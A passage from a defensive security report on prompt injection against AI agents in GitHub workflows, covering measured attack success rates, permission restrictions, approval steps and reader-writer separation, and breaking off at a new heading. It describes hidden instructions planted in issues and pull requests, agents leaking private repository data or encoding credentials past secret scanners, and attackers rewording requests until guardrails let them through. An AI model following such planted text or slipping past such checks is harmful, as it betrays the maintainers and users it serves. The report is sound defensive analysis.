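Larger tests give more precise rates, though for agents in general rather than for GitHub workflows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants tried to manipulate the agent without its user noticing, in 41 scenarios that covered coding, computer use and other tools. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

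Dziemian and colleagues also found 95 attacks that worked against a Qwen model but against none of the closed models. When an attack written for one model is replayed on another and fails, the failure may therefore reveal little about whether a tailored attack would succeed.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic reports that the largest safety gains for agents were in resisting prompt injection, including in coding. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures. On one benchmark, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases when allowed 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

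These comparisons come from Anthropic, which sells one of the models. Its rivals publish less, so there is little to check the comparisons against. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of use, including coding, and showed the effect of repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta relied on AgentDojo, one of the simulators that missed most of the working attacks in the pipeline tests.

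The rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 0.5% of the time in the competition but 4.7% of the time in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, probably because the benchmark used only very strong attacks, while the competition's average includes weak ones. The setting can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

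### Why a low rate is not safety

A result of zero can mean very little if the test was short. For zero successes in *n* runs, the upper end of the usual 95% range (the Wilson interval) is

**3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)**

If an attack fails in all five runs, the upper limit on its success rate is 43.4%, the figure that Isbarov and colleagues give for each of their results with no successful attacks. An attack that works 43% of the time would still fail five times in a row in about 6% of such tests. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 380 runs without a success.

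That limit is probably too pessimistic for the table as a whole. Every attack on GitHub either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. If many of the true rates were near 40%, some attacks would have had mixed results. The 26 failed combinations of model and ordinary text add up to 130 failed runs. If all the combinations had the same success rate, which is a generous assumption, the upper limit on that rate would be about 3%. Even a 3% rate would be high, because an attacker can keep opening new issues for free.

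The earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, assumed that the attempts were independent. Developers' test results provide a check on that assumption. The tests differ, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | 38% in 10, 99% in 100 |
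| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% in 15 |

Repeated attempts raise the attacker's success rate in every row, but by less than they would if attempts were independent, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks might always succeed in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. The attacker would then succeed in 2% of scenarios whether they made one attempt or 100 in each. The 63% is therefore better read as a warning about scale than as a forecast.

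A maintainer can't tell from an average rate whether their own workflow is one of the weak ones. If it is, an attacker may need only a few tries. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these are treated as 129 independent runs, that result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 2.9%, and it concerns web browsing rather than reviewing pull requests.

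### Rare attacks and widespread exposure

Nobody has measured the rate of hidden attacks among items read by agents that hold write tools. The 43 hidden attacks found among 142.7 million items work out to one in 3.3 million, but most of those items went to repositories where no agent was likely to read them. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the risk to the hundreds of exposed workflows is mostly theoretical.

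The attacks were also unevenly spread. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and the Gemini CLI repository received four between March and August 2026. Codex's labelling workflow is among the 496 that Wang and colleagues judged exploitable, and in April 2026 people hid two attacks on triage agents in issues in the Codex repository. In the replay, GPT-5.6 Luna followed the instructions in both and printed details of its environment. There is no evidence that either attack worked against the real agent.

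A deliberate attack in the next year seems unlikely for a small project whose bot can only label and comment, and the damage would usually be modest. A well-known project should expect attempts. If its agent can reach release credentials, one successful attack may be enough to publish an unauthorised release, as happened with Cline.

Attacks are rare now because of what attackers choose to do, and they can change their choices faster than maintainers can change thousands of workflow files. Wang and colleagues' detector checked all 13,392 workflows in about 12 minutes on one server, and an attacker could build something similar. Old attacks also stay online unless someone removes them. When Nakibly and Babo looked again in November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact. Some were in issues that maintainers had closed, but any agent that opened those issues would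 still receive the instructions.

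## Restricting permissions, tools and callers

Most advice to maintainers is to keep the combined agent but restrict it. A maintainer can narrow its token's permissions, give it fewer tools, remove some of the text it reads, or limit who can start it. These changes are often small, and some work very well against particular attacks. But unless the agent stops serving outsiders, it still reads their text while holding the write tool its task requires.

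### Restrictions tested in live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested the main restrictions using nine attacks delivered by pull request and five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting a vulnerability or a gap in the tests. They ran each attack and task five times under each configuration.

| Configuration | Benign tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still succeed (of 9) | Attacks that remain |
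|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 | 9 | All |
| Checkout does not save the token | 5 | 6 | Four that manipulate the review; theft of the Gemini API key; running up the bill |
| Restricted tools | 4 | 5 | Four that manipulate the review; running up the bill |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 4 | 3 | Two in the pull request description; running up the bill |
| Author filter | 4 | 0 | None of these nine |
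| Advisory-only permissions | 4 | 9 | All, though the agent can no longer merge by itself |
| Token not saved, tools restricted and Markdown removed | 4 | 2 | Manipulating the review through the description; running up the bill |
| The same three restrictions plus the author filter | 3 | 0 | None of these nine |

All nine attacks had already worked in the undefended workflows, so the counts show which attacks each restriction blocks, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The estimate of lost service is rough because it is based on only five benign tasks.

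Configuring the checkout step not to save the workflow token on the runner was the only restriction with no drawback. It takes one line in the workflow file, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository, with or without an AI agent. It stopped three attacks because the agent could no longer find the token in the Git configuration. The other six attacks didn't need that copy of the token. One targeted the Gemini API key, which was in the memory of a running program, four only had to change what the reviewer wrote, and one only had to make the reviewer write a great deal.

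Advisory-only permissions let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it. All nine attacks still reached their original goals, but none of those goals was a merge, so the table can't show the restriction's main benefit. A person now makes the final decision, but may base it on a false review. If a planted instruction makes the agent overlook an unsafe comparison in a security module, the maintainer reads a favourable comment and may merge the module.

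For projects that want fully automated review of outside contributions, Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the unsaved token, restricted tools and Markdown removal. This combination does not stop two attacks. One of them, running up the bill, has no precise remedy in the workflow file. But a maintainer can add a step that rejects very long descriptions, and Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* suggests capping the number of turns and the running time to control costs.

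In this test, the author filter alone brought the count to zero. With the other three restrictions added, the count stayed at zero and the agent completed one fewer benign task. Those restrictions would matter against attacks that the filter misses, such as an instruction file that someone merged before the maintainers added the filter.

### Token scopes

A read-only token can't change the repository, whatever the agent reads. Maintainers can set each job's scope separately, so a triage job can write to issues while the test job can only read code. But the scope limits only that credential. Cline's triage bot had a nearly minimal workflow token, but an attacker could still reach the release through the bot's shell and shared cache.

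The agent may also have more access than the workflow file grants. By default, Anthropic's action signs in through a GitHub App, which has its own permissions. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic listed 13 permissions that an owner grants when installing the app, including write access to workflow files. The action relies on three of them, for code, issues and pull requests. GitHub doesn't let the owner accept only those three, so a project that wants to grant fewer permissions has to create its own app.

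Anthropic's example review workflow gives the workflow token read-only access to pull requests, yet Claude posts comments on them, presumably through the app. An auditor who checked only the permissions in the workflow file could conclude that the agent only reads third-party text, when it can also write.

A credential's lifetime matters as well as its scope. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Security* tells maintainers who let people without write access trigger the action to use the workflow token, which expires when the job ends. A personal access token stays the same from run to run, so an attacker might recover it piece by piece. Microsoft recommends a separate API key for each workflow and environment, and alerts for unusual use. These measures don't prevent theft, but they make a stolen credential less useful and easier to notice.

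### Tool lists without a shell

Restricting the agent's tools blocked all four credential thefts in the test. It cost one benign task, which needed a shell.

An agent can also reach secrets without a shell. In Anthropic's action, shell commands could run in a sandbox without the job's credentials, but Microsoft found that the file-reading tool ran outside it. Planted text could get the agent to use that tool to read a file containing the Anthropic API key. Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported the problem. Until then, a maintainer could have removed the shell and still left the key exposed through a file-reading tool that seemed harmless.

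Microsoft also describes an attack that needed neither a shell nor a secret. The target was a bot that worked on a fork of a large documentation project and had tools for searching the repository, reading files and opening pull requests. Someone filed an issue that looked like a feature request. The bot followed it and opened a pull request containing hidden code that could steal visitors' login sessions if anyone merged and published it. Microsoft believes the person was using the fork to test attacks. All three tools were reasonable for a bot meant to resolve issues, so an audit for unnecessary tools would have found little to remove.

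Maintainers can also limit how often the agent uses a tool. Anthropic's action has a setting that caps how many times Claude may call a particular script in one run. Anthropic's example is a limit of two calls to a script that edits labels. In the calendar project, such a cap would prevent one malicious issue from making the agent relabel the whole tracker. It would still allow one wrong label, which is enough to hide a security report if the script accepts any issue number.

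### Instruction files and hidden text

Removing every Markdown file from the checkout defeats the instruction-file attacks in the test because the agent cannot load the planted file, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing documentation changes in those files. Isbarov and colleagues point out that filtering by path is not a substitute, since an attacker can include an ordinary code change alongside the instruction file.

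A more precise repair is to replace the contributor's settings with the project's own. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, Anthropic's action has done this since version 1.0.74 by restoring the .claude folder and the .mcp.json file from the pull request's target branch. Before that, a contributor's versions could run code on the runner and expose secrets. Maintainers should check that the restoration also covers CLAUDE.md and any other instruction file their agent loads.

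For workflows that run with the project's secrets, Anthropic recommends keeping the project's own branch in the main folder. If the agent needs the contributor's files, the workflow can put them in a subfolder. The agent then starts with the project's trusted settings, which should block any settings the contributor has planted, but the code and comments it reads there are still third-party text.

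Hidden text is easier to remove. Anthropic's action strips HTML comments, invisible characters, image descriptions and hidden attributes before Claude reads the content. Anthropic warns that people may find new ways to hide text. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, none of the 43 attacks worked once they had removed the HTML comments, but this result is limited because they had collected attacks that hid in those comments. Stripping also does not remove visible text, such as the issue title in the Cline demonstration.

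Stripping also causes problems for projects that pass messages between their own agents in hidden comments, because it removes those messages too. That may be an improvement, since they are easy to forge. If the filter works, the maintainer and the agent at least read the same text.

Anthropic's action can also pass the agent only comments from named people. This removes one source from S(a), but the agent still reads the issue or pull request itself.

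Microsoft also advises telling the model, in its standing instructions, that all repository text is untrusted and that it should refuse anything outside its one task. Microsoft expects this to stop simple attacks but presents it as only one layer of defence. Wang and colleagues gave workflows no credit for such instructions, because the model has to interpret them alongside the attacker's text. Both positions are reasonable, since the instruction is easy to add and may lower the attack success rate but leaves W(a) unchanged.

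### Network limits

Some agents have restricted internet access by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default mode that turns off network access when Codex runs on a developer's machine. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, Anthropic limits network access by default and allows pushes only to the current branch.

Network limits stop an agent from sending a secret straight to an attacker's server, but a code-review agent can still post it on GitHub. Even a short list of approved sites can allow a leak, as happened through Hugging Face's download counts.

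Blocking network access also doesn't fully protect secrets. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes a read-only setting that prevents Codex from changing files or using the network. OpenAI warns against relying on this setting alone to protect secrets, because Codex still runs with elevated privileges on the runner. If Codex's answer contains a secret, the workflow could then leak it by using that answer, for example by posting it as a comment.

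### Caller checks

A caller check limits who can start the agent. The author filter in the table is one such check, and it blocked all nine attacks because each came from someone outside the trusted list. Honest outsiders aren't on the list either, so they lose the automated review. The person who fixed the calendar library's leap-year bug would have to wait for a maintainer. Maintainers would keep the automated review, although they need it least.

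The check also doesn't verify who wrote the text. OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, has a workflow in which Claude reviews a pull request only when an owner, member or collaborator requests it in a comment. OpenWrt's *Claude Code Review* gives the workflow token read access to code and write access to pull requests. A maintainer can still request a review of an outsider's pull request, and the agent then reads third-party text with the same tools it would have without the check.

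Of the 1,033 AI-assisted actions that Wang and colleagues examined, only 21 offer a built-in caller check. The share is still at most 3% after excluding the 301 actions that use no language model. It is higher when weighted by use, because the 21 include Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions, which are among the most widely used.

Wang and colleagues also found 881 workflows in which outsiders' text could reach an agent or a later script that acts on the agent's output. Of these, 362 (41%) had an effective guard.

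| Where the guard was | Workflows | Share of the 881 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the action | 306 | 34.7% |
| Only in the maintainers' workflow | 27 | 3.1% |
| In both | 29 | 3.3% |
| No effective guard | 519 | 58.9% |

Maintainers had added an effective guard of their own in only 56 workflows. Most of the protection came from the action's developers, so a vendor's defaults probably protect more workflows than advice to maintainers does. Anthropic's two components allow a rough comparison. The lower-level one, claude-code-base-action, has no caller check, and Wang and colleagues judged 20 of the 227 workflows using it (about 9%) to be exploitable. For the main action, which checks callers by default, the figure was 0.2%. The projects that use the lower-level component may also differ in other ways.

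Maintainers can also weaken a check without realising it. Anthropic's action rejects bots by default, but a maintainer can allow named bots or all bots. Anthropic warns that the action doesn't check whether an allowed bot has any rights in the repository. Since anyone can create a GitHub App, allowing all bots on a public project may let a stranger start the agent through their own app.

Anthropic calls the option to admit people without write access "risky" and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that a researcher found that a configuration using this option could let attackers steal GitHub tokens.

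### What the vendors' defaults allow

The three main actions have different defaults. The table shows the defaults that Anthropic and OpenAI document, and what researchers found for Google's action.

| Action | Date | Who can start it | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 November 2026 | People with write access; no bots unless listed | With a plain-text prompt, no shell or GitHub access until the maintainer grants it |
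| Codex | Undated | People with write access, plus anyone the maintainer lists | Broad access to the runner, but no administrator rights |
| Gemini CLI | 2026 | Anyone the workflow admits, as the action originally had no caller check | In Google's example, five shell commands that read or print text |

Anthropic's documented defaults are the strictest of the three, but they don't always apply. If the maintainer gives Claude a skill (a packaged set of instructions) instead of a plain prompt, the skill can bring its own tools. A maintainer who copies the triage example that Isbarov and colleagues tested loses both defaults in the table, because that example allows any caller and doesn't restrict the tools.

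OpenAI removes Codex's administrator rights before the agent starts, which makes it harder to read secrets from other programs' memory. Maintainers have to set most other limits themselves, including the sandbox.

Google's action left more of the work to maintainers. Wang and colleagues found that outsiders could attack even Google's official example for triaging issues. Google fixed the example after they reported the problem.

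GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a different product from its Copilot agent, limit the agent more strictly. The agent has read-only permissions by default, and a separate job carries out any writes, which is a form of role separation.

### The write that the task requires

Even if the calendar project applied every restriction short of refusing outsiders, a stranger could still influence the label on their own issue, because the triage bot's task is to choose that label. Least privilege removes only the authority a task doesn't require, so the agent that reads the stranger's text keeps the authority it needs for the task.

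That may be good enough for a label, but the result is worse when the smallest useful write is itself dangerous. An agent that approves pull requests needs permission to approve them, and one that repairs failed builds needs permission to change code. Even if a maintainer removes every other permission, a successful injection will still give the attacker the one that matters most.

### Human approval before a run

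GitHub can require a maintainer to approve workflow runs triggered by outside contributors. Refusing a run prevents every attack in the table, including the one that runs up the bill, because the agent never starts, but an approved run leaves the agent as exposed as before. Isbarov and colleagues therefore treat this requirement as a different kind of service and give it no row in their table.

Under this arrangement, the maintainer has to judge whether a contribution is safe before the agent has reviewed it. Anthropic recommends checking the raw text of everything outside contributors submit, since the rendered page may omit some of it. A pull request description alone can have up to 65,536 characters, or more than 10,000 English words. The maintainer would also have to look for instruction files among the changes. A maintainer who did all this properly would already have done much of the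 agent's review.

A maintainer's approval covers only the version of the text they reviewed. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw that let a collaborator without write access add material to a run after a maintainer had authorised it. A safer workflow would record what the maintainer approved and give the agent only that version.

### Human approval before a write

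The other option is to let the agent read and work freely, then ask a person before anything takes effect. By default, when someone mentions Claude in a comment and asks for a change, Anthropic's action puts the code on a new branch and replies with a link, which a person has to follow to open the pull request. Codex can ask for approval before it calls a connected tool with side effects, and OpenAI says Codex always asks if the tool's description marks the action as destructive. That protection depends on the tool's developer describing the action accurately.

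This kind of approval puts an independent decision between the stranger's text and its effect, which no change to the agent's permissions can do. Suppose again that each attack has a 1% chance of getting past the model, and that the approver rejects 90% of those that do. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from about 63% to about 10%. The benefit could be smaller, because a plausible story that misleads the model may also mislead the approver.

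How much an approver catches depends on what they can see. A strange download link in a draft comment is easy to notice. A wrong label is harder to notice, because the approver has to open the issue to know it's wrong. When an attack has made a reviewing agent leave out a finding, the draft contains nothing suspicious, and the approver would have to review the code again to discover what was missing.

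What approvers can catch also depends on how the change is shown to them. The documentation bot's pull request contained an image tag that was invisible on the finished page. A maintainer could have found it by reading the changed lines, but not by looking only at a preview. An approver who also sees the raw issue and its author's name can judge whether the proposed action makes sense, but a box with only the option to allow or refuse a tool call gives them little information for that decision.

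People also get tired of approving an agent's actions. Anthropic calls this "prompt fatigue" in its 2025 documentation for Claude Code. The tool offers lists of frequently used commands that no longer need approval, and a mode for accepting edits in batches. Invariant Labs suspected that many developers turn off approval prompts altogether.

The rarity of attacks makes approval fatigue worse. A maintainer might approve thousands of harmless labels and never meet a malicious one, so approving without reading almost always turns out fine. Pre-approving routine commands reduces the number of requests, but it means deciding about text nobody has seen yet, which is how Claude Code's web fetching became a way to leak secrets.

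Projects can make approval more useful by saving it for rare, serious writes, such as changing code or publishing a release. A maintainer who gets two such requests a week can reasonably read the source text and the exact change before answering. They are unlikely to do that for every label a triage bot applies across hundreds of issues, so the bot needs a protection that doesn't depend on someone reading each request.

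## Giving reading and writing to separate agents

A project can separate third-party text from write tools, without asking a person to approve every request, by splitting the agent into two roles. The reader sees the text but has no write tool, and the writer has the tool but never sees the text. The reader passes its results to the writer, or to an ordinary script, as data called the handoff. Security engineers call this privilege separation and used it long before language models.

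### From login servers to language models

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied privilege separation to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a remote computer. An OpenSSH server accepts data from anyone who connects. It also needs the highest privileges on the machine throughout a session, so one bug in the code that handled a stranger's data could give the stranger control of the whole machine. Least privilege did not solve this because, as Provos and colleagues point out, an attacker who takes over a program that follows the rule still gains whatever privileges the program needs.

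The solution splits the server into two processes. A privileged parent, the monitor, starts an unprivileged child that handles all the network traffic. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks it against a short list of operations allowed at that stage of the login. For example, the child never receives the server's private key, but it can request a signature made with that key. If the child makes a forbidden request, the monitor shuts down.

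Provos and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fully control the child process, and designed the system so that the attacker would gain little by it. They changed about 2% of the existing code and added roughly 3,000 lines, with no significant effect on login times. The new design would have limited the damage from several past OpenSSH bugs, including some that nobody knew about when they wrote it.

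Two decades later, Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a similar split for assistants that read email. A privileged model takes the user's request and holds the tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted content and has no tools, because Willison expects it could "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

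Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the email and the summary as variables and gives the privileged model only the variable names. The privileged model then sends an instruction to show the user the contents of the summary variable. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories, the controller verifies the answer and then passes it to the privileged model.

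The quarantined model can still decide what a variable contains, so if it is hijacked, it could supply a false address that the privileged model would use without seeing. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, converts the user's request into steps in a Python-like language and checks where the data in each step may go. Willison accepts that CaMeL addresses a flaw in his pattern.

In OpenSSH, the privileged side was ordinary code, which doesn't follow instructions written into a request. The privileged side of the Dual LLM pattern is a model that might follow them, so the designer has to keep third-party text away from it. A build pipeline can often use ordinary code on the privileged side, as OpenSSH did, because applying a label or posting a comment doesn't require a language model.

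### What the reader cannot do

The guarantee that separation provides is narrow but firm:

**If the software around the reader offers it no write tool, and its process has no credential or other route to the same effect, nothing the reader's model outputs can carry out that write directly.**

This holds even if every injection succeeds, because the software that executes tool requests has no such tool to run. A refusal rate, by contrast, can change with the next model or the next attack. The condition about other routes is essential because a reader agent with no commenting tool can still comment if it has a shell and a workflow token with write access.

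The guarantee does not cover what happens after the handoff. In the authority formula, W(a) includes writes that later jobs make using the model's output, so separation alone does not reduce a stranger's authority to zero. Let H be the set of handoffs that the project's checks accept, and let f(h) be what a fixed script does when it receives the handoff h. By hijacking the reader, a stranger can cause at most one effect from the set

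**{ f(h) : h ∈ H }**

If the calendar project's script accepts one of six labels and applies it to the issue that started the run, a stranger can choose among those six labels for that issue. If a second agent does the writing instead, the maintainers can't list the possible effects as precisely, because the model may respond to the same handoff in different ways. At most, the stranger could then cause anything the second agent's tools allow.

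Removing the reader's tools therefore achieves little if the next job carries out any instruction in the reader's answer. Many of the workflows built on GitHub's text-only ai-inference component have this weakness.

### A separated pull request reviewer

Suppose the calendar project rebuilds its pull request reviewer this way. The workflow uses pull_request_target, under a policy that allows it, because an ordinary run from a fork lacks the access these jobs need. The workflow never checks out the contributor's files, and the reading agent requests the diff as text.

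| Job | What it receives | What it holds | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, an agent | The pull request's text and diff | A read-only token; access to the model through a proxy that keeps the key | One file of findings |
| Check, a script | The file of findings | No credentials | The same file, or an error |
| Writer, a script | The checked file | Permission to write to pull requests | One review comment |

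Each job runs on its own fresh machine, and only the file passes from one to the next. The check confirms that the file is below a size limit, that it contains exactly the expected fields, and that every finding refers to a file and line in the diff. If anything is wrong, the run stops without posting a comment. The writer takes the pull request's number from GitHub's event record, not from the file, so the reader can't redirect the comment to someone else's pull request.

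Suppose the leap-year contributor uses the description to take complete control of the reader and tell it to approve the change. The reader has no approval tool. It might add an approval field to the file, but the check would reject the file, and the writer's script has no approval step. The reader can still leave out a real problem, because a file with no findings is valid. Maintainers should therefore trust a favourable review from this design no more than one from a combined agent.

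A reader that handles text from several strangers may also need to be split up. If one reader sorts ten new issues together, a malicious issue can affect the labels of the other nine. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies a set of secure designs to ten case studies, including software engineering agents. One design, summarised by Willison, gives each document to its own sub-agent and combines the results afterwards. In the example, an agent looking for this month's invoices has each sub-agent answer only whether its file is relevant. With one reader per issue, a malicious issue could change only its own label.

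### Safe outputs in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's Agentic Workflows offers a ready-made version of this separation. Maintainers describe a task in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow. The threat model in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

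The agent runs in a job with read-only permissions. To comment or open a pull request, it calls a tool that records the request in a file without carrying it out. GitHub calls these recorded requests safe outputs. After the agent finishes, separate jobs carry out the requests that pass the checks, and each job has permission only for its own kind of write.

Some of the checks are ordinary code. Maintainers list the kinds of write they allow and can cap the number, for example at three pull requests per run. The software can also remove links and known secrets from the content. GitHub's *Security Architecture* also describes a separate AI model that looks for leaked secrets and malicious code and returns a pass or a fail. This model reads text that a hijacked agent may have written, so an attacker might fool it too. But it has no write permissions, and the limits on the kind and number of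 writes would still apply if it wrongly passed something.

The agent's container holds no secrets. A proxy keeps the model's API key and forwards the agent's requests to the provider. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to authenticate code already running inside the container, so a hijacked agent may still be able to run up charges through the proxy, even though it can't read the key.

The defaults also keep out much of the text that would test the design. On public repositories, the agent's tools for reading GitHub return only content from owners, members and collaborators. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that workflows started by a pull request do not run for forks unless the maintainers allow it. A project has to relax some of these settings to serve outsiders. The text of the event that starts a run instead goes through a filter that neutralises HTML tags and removes untrusted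 links, but would not change a plausible request in ordinary English.

### GitLost: a leak through a permitted comment

The main reported failure of this design involves such a request. Levi's *GitLost*, a disclosure by the security company Noma, describes how an outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by opening an issue in one of its public ones.

According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and the agent read the issue's title and body. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories and request a comment through safe outputs. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that the researchers' issue looked like a request from sales leadership. The agent fetched readme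 files from public and private repositories, and the workflow posted them in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails blocked some versions of the request, but the researchers reworded it until a version worked.

The separation worked as intended. The agent never had write permission, and the workflow posted one comment, as its maintainers had allowed. But the reader had access to private data and could pass free text to the writer, which would publish it. The guarantee limits what the reader can write but not what it can read. A filter for known secrets would not help much, since a private readme file contains no password to match.

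Noma says the flaw cannot be fixed in code, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, which also reported that GitHub had not yet documented it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to the configuration. Both can be true, but the second explanation is more useful to a maintainer. A workflow token acts only on its own repository, so someone must have given this agent wider access, and restricting it to the public repository would have prevented the leak. SecurityWeek lists minimum permissions among Noma's own recommendations. Least privilege therefore still matters when separate agents read and write, especially for limiting what the reading agent can see.

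### Cheng and Tsao's experiment

Cheng and Tsao made the best direct measurement of separation in March 2026, when they tested it on an email assistant. They took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which contestants planted instructions in emails to make an assistant send an unauthorised message. Of the challenge's 461,640 submissions, 41,173 succeeded in the first phase, and removing duplicates left 22,899 different attacks.

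Cheng and Tsao first ran all 22,899 against a single agent that could both read and send email. The agent used GPT-5-mini on the OpenClaw platform. The 649 attacks that succeeded became the test set for three defences:

- **Structured output alone:** a single agent still reads and sends email, but has to summarise the emails in JSON, a format with named fields such as sender, subject and summary.
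- **Two agents:** the reader can only store a summary. The writer can retrieve the summary and send email, but never sees the original messages.
- **Both:** two agents, with the summary in JSON.

The table shows how many attacks still succeeded. In two of the tasks, the software also retrieved relevant material and added it to the model's input.

| Task | Attacks | Structured output alone | Two agents | Both |
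|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten emails with retrieval | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten emails with retrieval, where the attacker wants budget figures | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **649** | **92 (14.18%)** | **2 (0.31%)** | **0** |

Structured output alone did worst because the agent that read the attack could still send email. Splitting the agent into a reader and a writer took email access away from the reader, and only two attacks got through. Those two must have worked through the reader's summary, since the writer saw nothing else. Putting the summary in JSON stopped both, although injected content still reached many of the summaries. A script also scanned the JSON for suspicious patterns, but Cheng and Tsao set it only to record what it found, so it didn't block any attacks.

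Cheng and Tsao's figure of a 323-fold improvement over the single agent may be too high. They selected the 649 attacks because each had beaten the single agent once, so the baseline attack success rate is 100% by construction. A model's responses vary, so some of these attacks might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence, and Cheng and Tsao don't report a second run of the baseline. The comparison between defences is more reliable because each defence faced the same 649 attacks again. In that comparison, 46 times fewer attacks succeeded against two agents than against structured output alone.

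The difference between two successful attacks without JSON and none with it is too small to prove that JSON helped. If both versions of the two-agent design were equally safe, both successes would fall in the version without JSON about a quarter of the time. No successes in 649 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%, by the Wilson formula.

No attacker adapted to the defence, either. The contestants wrote their attacks for older models in a different system, and Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to survive a summary and influence the second agent. They tested one model and did not measure how well the two agents did the assistant's normal work. Separation also suits an email assistant, which can often act on a short summary, better than an agent that repairs code, which may need the exact error message. The experiment is good evidence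 that splitting the roles matters more than formatting the output, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for pull request reviewers.

### How separation comes undone

Willison worried from the start that a developer adding features to a separated system would mistakenly let untrusted text reach the privileged model. In a code repository, the easiest way to make this mistake is to let the writing agent re-read the original thread. The agent needs the issue's number to reply in the right place, and if it also has a tool for reading issues, it may open the issue to check the context. One agent then has both the stranger's text in its context window and the write tool, as it did before the roles were separated.

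The text can also return through GitHub itself. An agent using safe outputs can't refer to an issue it has just requested, because the issue doesn't exist until a later job creates it. SSW, a software consultancy, therefore recommends chaining two workflows, one that creates issues and another that opens pull requests linked to them. In SSW's example, a person starts the chain to deal with outdated documentation. If the first agent had read strangers' text, its issues could pass that text to the second agent as the project's own content.

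A folder or cache shared between agents is harder to notice. The two Codex runs in OpenAI's duplicate finder had separate roles, but the first could leave an instruction file in the folder where the second started. Elad Meged, who found that flaw, argues in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that harmless-looking decisions can combine into an attack. One stage approves a command that appears safe, another publishes the output by default, and "neither decision is wrong alone". Reviewing each stage separately would miss this, much as auditing each agent separately misses what their combined tools can do.

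GitHub's design may have a similar gap. Its May 2026 diagram of Agentic Workflows shows the agent's job saving a cache before the detection job begins. A hijacked agent might be able to leave files in that cache for a later run, even if the detection job blocked everything the agent asked to publish. GitHub's change to caches in June should prevent this for runs that outsiders can trigger, unless the project has opted out.

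Separation also fails to protect a secret in the reading agent's environment. GitHub's Copilot agent, one of the targets of Comment and Control, removed sensitive values from the environment of the shell commands it ran. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains that the agent could still read those values from the program that started the commands. The agent encoded the values, which got them past a secret scanner, and pushed them to the repository, exposing four credentials.

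A separate reading agent couldn't push anything, but it could put an encoded key in the handoff for the writing agent to publish. GitHub's redaction of agent output would probably miss the encoded key because it looks for exact matches. It is safer to keep the secret off the reading agent's machine, as the proxy does with the model's key.

### What separation costs

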